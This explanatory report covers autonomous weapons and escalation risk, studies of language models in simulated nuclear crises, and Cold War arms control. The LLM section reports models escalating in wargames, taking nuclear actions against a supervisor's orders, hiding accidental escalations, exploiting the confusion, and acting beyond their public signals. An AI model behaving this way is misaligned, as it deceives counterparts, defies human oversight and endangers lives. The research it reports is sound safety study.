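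According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the Patriot crew had followed its rules for self-defence. Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, the Patriot's software defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly, and the rules for firing gave friendly aircraft too little protection. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and that vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. The battery was therefore working in "autonomous mode", which here meant without those links to other units, but the crew still made the decision to fire.

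On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 received a cockpit warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it without killing anyone. On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The F-16 incident is a small example of the feared exchange, because one automated system's mistake triggered a warning from another and led to an attack. It went no further because the F-16 and the Patriot battery were on the same side.

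Army investigators blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues quote the investigators' finding that the Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, Michael Vane, the general in charge of air-defence artillery, complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate.

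Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft was American or British. The same base-rate problem made nuclear alarms unreliable. But the Patriot crew thought it faced a missile and had perhaps seconds to question the display.

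*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. It argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction, which it traces to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its code. The foreword to Hawley's report *Patriot Wars* describes a complex mix of human and machine failures, which seems the best reading. The software produced the wrong symbol, and the crews had learned not to doubt it. Better training would address only the crews' trust in the software.

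*Machine Failing* also covers a case with an actual adversary. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Iran called the attack deliberate, yet about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown helped convince Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. If they are right, a terrible mistake can frighten a government into stopping, but planners can't count on that outcome.

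Misidentification has continued since the Patriot cases. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members survived.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises a related question about how carefully people check targets that software helped find. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes the use of Maven, a decision-support system, in striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many officers can work at once and may have prepared targets weeks earlier.

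One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used an AI model from Anthropic at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the model had in the strike.

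The use of Maven in the war suggests that decision-support software can increase the number of targets a military attacks in a day. If careful checking does not increase at the same rate, mistakes become more likely, and a mistaken strike on a school or an embassy could widen a smaller conflict. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people approve the strikes. The case also does not show that software caused the war to escalate, because political leaders had already decided on a large bombing campaign.

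### One fault in every weapon

Copies of the same software tend to make the same errors, whereas human errors usually vary from person to person. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line in 2007, when a software fault disabled navigation, fuel systems and some communications on all of them. The pilots returned safely, but the fault would have mattered a great deal on the first day of a war.

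Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict if many of them make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship. If their errors are independent, about one drone will attack a fishing boat, and the government that launched it can apologise. If the errors all come from the same line of code, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every drone will make the mistake at the same time. The average number of mistaken attacks is one in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous attacks look deliberate, and the victim's government may have little reason to believe they were an accident.

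Hackers also target shared software. Horowitz and colleagues worry about "catalytic escalation", in which a third party takes control of one state's weapon and uses it to attack another state. The attacked state might have little time to work out who was responsible. Software faults and hacking both occur, but neither is known to have widened a war in this way.

Ordinary safeguards help more here than against feedback between rivals. An army can use different software in different units, introduce updates gradually and prevent weapons from attacking in large numbers without new approval. Each measure adds expense or delay, so a military that expects a sudden attack may be reluctant to adopt it.

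### Signals of restraint

Governments often try to end a confrontation with actions that still look hostile. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran had given warning, nobody at the base died, and President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice. He announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran later that day.

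A sensor at Al Udeid would have detected ballistic missiles flying towards an American base. The attack signaled restraint because it came with a diplomatic warning, used few missiles and targeted a base that had largely emptied. Understanding that signal required knowledge from outside the battle. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

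This mechanism remains an inference, because the missile defences in Qatar had no authority to retaliate against Iran and no state is known to have let software decide on such retaliation. But the same problem could arise at a smaller scale, between two patrols at sea. A warning shot can resemble the start of an attack, and a ship turning to leave may briefly point its weapons at the other side. Designers could write rules for the situations they foresee, but adversaries in a crisis often have to improvise.

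People also misread signals. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain may have mistaken American practice depth charges for an attack. Autonomous weapons would add to the danger only if they were worse than people at interpreting signals, which they probably are when a signal is unusual.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people and would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He added that it would have made a big difference if an American had been aboard. An Iranian commander said his forces had also tracked a nearby American aircraft carrying 35 people and had chosen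 not to fire on it.

Trump's decision to cancel the strikes is the best-known evidence that uncrewed forces can prevent escalation. He may have had other reasons, but his explanation is consistent with how the United States responded when a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq in December 2019. It blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed the group, and within a week had killed Iran's most prominent general.

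The same episode supports Altmann and Sauer's opposite concern, that governments take greater risks when they have no crew to lose. If the Iranian commander was telling the truth, Iran fired partly because the drone had no crew. RAND's wargame similarly suggested that crewed systems may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. An attacker can expect retaliation for killing a crew but perhaps only a protest for destroying a drone.

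Whether uncrewed forces make war more likely depends on how many extra incidents they cause. If there are two serious incidents a year between crewed patrols, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a wider fight, the yearly risk is about 10 percent. Drones might cut the risk per incident to 0.5 percent, but with 20 incidents a year the yearly risk would still be about 10 percent, and with 40 it would be 18 percent.

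In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland in one night. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland asked to consult its allies, but NATO did not attack Russia. Russia denied that it had targeted Poland. Twenty crewed Russian bombers would have caused a far more dangerous crisis, but Russia would have been much less likely to send them. Using drones plausibly made the intrusion more likely and the response milder, and drones can have both effects without choosing their own targets.

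Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms would also make a surprise attack attractive, because they are cheap, risk no soldiers and can come from many directions at once. They concede that none of these advantages is radically new, but claim that the combination rewards whoever attacks first, which is the opposite of crisis stability. They also accept that the spiral between swarms would not occur if only one side had them.

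### Drones and nuclear forces

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. The drones hit long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. Pilots steered the drones, and Ukraine said that software could take over if a drone lost its link to the pilot.

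Cheap conventional drones had damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. Altmann and Sauer had warned that swarms might do this. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. Its missiles and submarines were untouched, so it could clearly still retaliate after a nuclear strike. The episode therefore gives little evidence of how Russia would react if it thought those forces were in danger.

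Altmann and Sauer think autonomous systems could put missile submarines at greater risk. Horowitz and colleagues are sceptical. A drone must detect an object underwater, recognise it as a missile submarine, locate it and report its position. The hunters must then track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited power, and radio works poorly under water. The submarine's own side can also jam, deceive or destroy the drones.

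Even a 90 percent chance of success at each of these five steps gives only a 59 percent chance of destroying one submarine. If four are at sea and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all four is about 12 percent. A single survivor could destroy many cities. States with few submarines have more reason to worry. Britain usually has only one on patrol, so an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of destroying every British submarine on patrol, which makes an attack much more tempting. A breakthrough in sensing would also help an attacker against every submarine at once, so the attempts would no longer be independent and the 12 percent estimate would not apply.

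More recent evidence mostly favours the sceptics. In January 2026 the Atlantic Council published the results of a wargame about a conflict over Taiwan, in which the American team had long-range underwater drones. The game did not test the drones against missile submarines, but according to the analysis they were slow, and their limited communications made it hard to redirect them quickly or share information. Both weaknesses would seriously hinder a hunt for submarines.

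An autonomous weapon that does not work can still cause harm if a rival believes it does. A state that thinks its submarines are vulnerable to such a weapon may put its forces on higher alert or delegate launch authority, and either step makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. An autonomous weapon might also hit a conventional headquarters whose communications also serve nuclear forces, and the state under attack could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

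Horowitz and colleagues add that if autonomous weapons give one side a decisive conventional advantage, the weaker side may rely more on nuclear threats. But if the weapons are cheap enough to help weaker states defend themselves, those states may rely less on nuclear weapons.

### Can automation buy time?

Faster machines can also give people more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software could sort through far more satellite and radar data than officers can, which could reassure a government that no surprise attack is coming. Better communications would make leaders less afraid of losing control of their forces.

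Defences that react automatically can also reduce the risk of escalation by preventing deaths. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them. People supervised these defences, but they relied heavily on computers to track the missiles and guide the interceptors. Israel responded with a limited strike several days later. If hundreds of people had died, its government would have faced much stronger pressure to retaliate at once.

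Uncrewed weapons could hold fire longer than crewed ones, because waiting to be certain of an attack doesn't put a crew at risk. An uncrewed ship can wait until it is actually hit. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge this argument but expect military competition to reward speed instead. They therefore disagree with Horowitz and colleagues largely about how militaries will choose to use autonomy. If militaries use it mainly to intercept missiles and process information, it may well reduce the risk of escalation, but rival swarms authorized to counterattack would probably increase that risk.

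Existing evidence is not enough to tell which effect would be larger. Patriot crews have trusted faulty automation, software faults have disabled several aircraft at once, and governments treat the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crew. The risk of a runaway battle between machines, by contrast, is inferred from financial markets and a wargame. Armies could learn more by running exercises, but they would have to guess how the enemy's software behaves, because rivals have strong reasons to keep it secret. The first full test of how two such forces interact might therefore take place in a real crisis.

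## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

Software can also escalate a conflict without controlling any weapons. American national security agencies have begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies are developing versions that suggest courses of action to senior officials. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The commander still makes the decision, but if the model proposes mostly threats, the commander will mostly be choosing among threats.

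Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that automation bias could in effect leave the model in charge. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Those promises do not cover the assessments and options those humans are given. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for using AI to speed up commanders' decisions includes links to nuclear command and communications.

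Tests of language models are much more relevant to advice and planning than to how two drone swarms would interact, because other software steers most drones.

### Early tests

Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

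All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Of the four models with the usual training, GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average escalation score per country rose from about 10 to 26 even in the neutral scenario, where the game began without a conflict. Countries kept building up their armed forces, although they could have gained political stability by disarming. Nuclear strikes were rare, at about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards helpful and harmless answers. It once justified a nuclear strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it," and such strikes made up about 7 percent of its actions.

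Elbaum and Panter repeated part of this game with one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But if a short instruction can more than halve the score, a careless or belligerent prompt might well raise it. The game also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

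Unlike the previous two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had people play the same game as the AI models. The 214 human players had military, intelligence, government and academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the teams were told that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and they had to plan what to do next.

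Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The models were poor at simulating disagreement. They played the game in much the same way whether the researchers described the team members as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", and the discussions they wrote had what the study calls a "farcical harmony". A planning staff that rehearses a crisis with such a model may never hear objections that a real colleague would raise.

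Better reasoning has not obviously solved the problem. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and others tested 12 later models, including some that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. In simulations, these models still took catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes, even against a supervisor's orders.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed experiment so far. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

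In each turn, a model assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an actual move, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The moves came from a 30-step ladder that Payne adapted from one by Herman Kahn. It ran from surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each step but no numbers. Any move at the nuclear level, including a threat, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was accidental.

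| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

*The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.*

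King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games and strategic attack was threatened in 76 percent. The first figure may be somewhat too high because it counts every move at or above the escalation step for tactical use, and two of the higher steps are threats. Payne records three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives figures of about 75 percent and about half. Counting by player rather than by game gives 76 and 43 percent, which may explain the difference.

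All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to launch. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear move that an accident then escalated to all-out war.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest move they made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

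Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, most of which were signals and threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but opponents de-escalated in only four of 28 cases after moves at or above the level of tactical use, according to an appendix to Payne's paper.

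### Accidents and deadlines

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the side responsible to consider telling its opponent, but no model said that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window because its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy told Khrushchev that the American U-2 over Soviet territory had strayed there by mistake and that he regretted it.

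Opponents generally mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But the suspicion had some basis in these games, because models often deliberately went further than they had signalled. In the middle of the escalation ladder, around the nuclear threshold, 70 percent of Claude's moves went further than it had announced.

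GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost to every other model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75 percent of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical strike and won. Its earlier caution had led its opponents to treat pushing it as safe.

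GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. This may well be the most important finding for anyone testing such systems, because a test without deadlines would have rated GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models. The difference is probably not due to chance. If the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3 percent of the time.

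A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifting power, while those with deadlines included a winner-take-all race for minerals, an enemy plot to overthrow the government, and an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario when the game did not enforce the time limit, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

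### Did the rules make the models escalate?

Payne's scenarios strongly encouraged conflict. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, "all options must be considered". In the alliance scenario, appearing weak would set off a cascade of defections.

The scoring also encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. In one contest between two copies of Claude, the copy that was behind by almost four points won in a single turn by threatening the other's cities while the other made a smaller nuclear threat. A concession would have lost territory automatically, and the scoring gave no reward for avoiding war. The absence of concessions therefore reflects the game's design as much as the models' tendencies.

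The rules cannot explain why the models behaved differently. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear use. The experiment is much better evidence that the choice of model matters than that AI in general tends toward nuclear war.

Payne's results are not evidence that models are more warlike than people, because no people played the game. Payne contrasts the results with the human record since 1945, but players in a game, who know that nobody will die, may use nuclear weapons more freely than a real president would.

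In the main published reply, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, nuclear wargame specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because the purpose of wargames is to study human judgment. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy, from which models learn, are mostly about threats and resolve and contain little on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts for private meetings that no model has read about.

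Payne hopes his games will eventually help predict how human leaders would behave, and this is a good objection to that use. The games are still relevant to military advice, because a buyer needs to know how the model itself behaves. If the training texts cause the bias, it could also appear in a planning tool.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong but not unlimited preference for restraint, which the deadline overcame. Panda and Reddie also say that he blames this training for making models escalate, but his hypothesis is closer to the opposite. It fits how GPT-4 behaved without this training in Rivera's game, though only OpenAI knows enough about GPT-5.2's training to check it.

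The language a model reasons in may also affect what it recommends. Payne ran every game in English, but Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

### A larger test with less drama

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoided several of these problems by using a benchmark with no opponent, score or winner. It consists of 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

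In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

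That looks very different from nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but part of the gap arises because each game includes many decisions. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects his scenarios and scoring, and the tendency of a long contest to put one side in a losing position. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, telling it that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised its rate of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points.

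The models' inconsistency is more worrying. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

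The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when it was advising North Korea and about 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines, and models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, covering foreign policy more generally, in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, so a model's behavior in one kind of test is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

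The models could only pick from a list of answers, while real advisers can ask for more information or propose a conditional offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would be more restrained or more consistent than the models.

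### What this means for a command post

Companies have already replaced many of these models, and a military system will have its own instructions, documents and tools, so none of these figures gives the chance that a deployed system will recommend a nuclear threat. They are more useful as a guide to testing. A military that wants to trust such a system should test the finished product, ask every question many times, and include scenarios with deadlines and losing positions, because a staff is most likely to want quick advice when it is losing and short of time.

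How much the advice matters depends on whether people follow it. The Patriot crews in Iraq trusted a faulty display when they had seconds to decide. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found less influence in a calmer setting. Participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, but their decisions did not differ. People may find advice about a rival government's intentions harder to ignore than advice about a donation, because they have much less knowledge of their own to weigh against it.

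## Which Cold War treaties limited weapons, and why did they hold or fail?

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but no treaty requires it. Between 1963 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union did sign treaties that banned or capped particular weapons. Two of the earliest, on nuclear testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons, are still in force. The treaties that limited the two countries' own missiles and missile defences have all ended, and the last of their successors expired in February 2026.

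### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 but soon deadlocked, mainly over inspections to detect underground tests. After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted something to cooperate on and turned to the stalled talks. The former Soviet negotiator Sokov (2025) points out in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* that the talks then took only months to finish. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

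The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and its military drawbacks were small. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) emphasises that the ban also made it much harder for any new country to develop a bomb, which mattered to Soviet leaders because they feared a West German one. West Germany accepted the treaty partly because the United States promised to keep a large force there. Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground.

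Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since. The ban therefore ended atmospheric testing but did very little to slow the arms race.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five countries that had already tested one could keep their arsenals but promised to pursue disarmament. The superpowers wanted the treaty because each new nuclear state would weaken their influence and might drag them into a war. To get it, the United States dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding an explicit ban on training allied crews to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime.

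Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons gained some assurance that their neighbours would do the same. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm was weaker than it sounded, because it required them to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude any.

In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might soon build nuclear weapons: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Four of them did, though South Africa later gave up its weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials once expected.

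Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are finding it harder to agree on anything new. In May 2026 their review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, largely because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026).

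### SALT I and the multiple warhead

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two missile-defence sites. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could keep about 1,620 on land and up to 950 on submarines.

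The Soviet Union wanted to stop an American missile-defence system that was technically ahead of its own, and President Nixon wanted to stop a Soviet missile build-up that the United States could not match. Opposition to the Vietnam War had turned many in Congress against new weapons, and in August 1969 Nixon's missile-defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Nixon privately shared some of his critics' doubts about the agreements but could not get a better deal.

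The SALT I freeze limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III, adding 1,100 warheads without adding a silo. Once the Soviet Union did the same, the advantage of striking first grew, although the talks were supposed to reduce it.

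The negotiators had discussed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, but the technology was already too far along. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968, 15 months before the talks opened. In the spring of 1970, shortly before deploying them, it proposed banning tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not tests, which would have let it catch up. Each side made an offer that protected its own position, and neither tried very hard to compromise.

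Technology outpaced diplomacy partly because American leaders valued their lead and chose not to delay deployment while the talks continued. The Nixon administration defended the agreement at home by pointing out that the United States would still be ahead in warheads when the agreement expired. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world in which both sides had multiple warheads.

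The superpowers returned to the problem two decades later with START II, signed in January 1993, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The dispute over missile defences thus helped to preserve multiple warheads, which had been developed partly out of fear of such defences.

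Autonomous weapons are at a similar stage now. A ban on an untested weapon requires every country to give up a possibility, but once the weapon has been tested, the leader must give up an advantage and the others must accept being behind. The drones that Russia and Ukraine are fitting with machine vision have already passed that point.

### Intermediate-range missiles

SALT II, a more comprehensive limit on long-range weapons, failed for political reasons. The two sides signed it in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone ratification. The treaty never took effect, although both sides broadly observed its limits for several years.

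The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, rather than just capping their number. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846, including the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. In return, the United States gave up 846, including the Pershing IIs that Soviet leaders feared could kill them within minutes.

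The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 32 years. In *Arms Control* (2021), published by the American think tank CSBA, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman traces its collapse partly to China, Pakistan and other countries that had never signed it and were building the missiles it banned for Russia and the United States. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained so strongly that his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, joked that the United States would leave the treaty if Russia left first. The two countries jointly tried to extend the ban to others, but none agreed.

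Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop a forbidden missile in secret. The United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Sokov believes the two governments made too little use of a commission created to settle such disputes and relied instead on occasional meetings and public accusations. The commission met in 2016 and 2017, without result. He does not claim the commission could have saved the treaty, and it probably could not have, because Russia wanted the missiles.

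### START and the end of limits

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 made the first large cuts in long-range weapons. Each side could keep 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The treaty halved the number of the largest Soviet missiles, which the United States most feared in a first strike, and gave the Soviet Union equal limits when it could no longer afford to compete. START ran its full term and expired in December 2009.

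New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department still found no large-scale Russian breach, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

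In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

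The United States and Russia could both add warheads to their missiles quickly. The 400 American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this force could double to as many as 800 warheads. American submarines could realistically add another 400 to 500 over many months. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Most of this spare capacity exists because the missiles can carry several warheads, a feature that SALT I did not limit.

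The Trump administration wants a new treaty that includes China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that China's build-up makes two-party treaties obsolete. He put China's arsenal at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2026, and projected 1,000 or more by 2030, according to RFE/RL. China has long answered that the United States and Russia must first reduce their larger arsenals.

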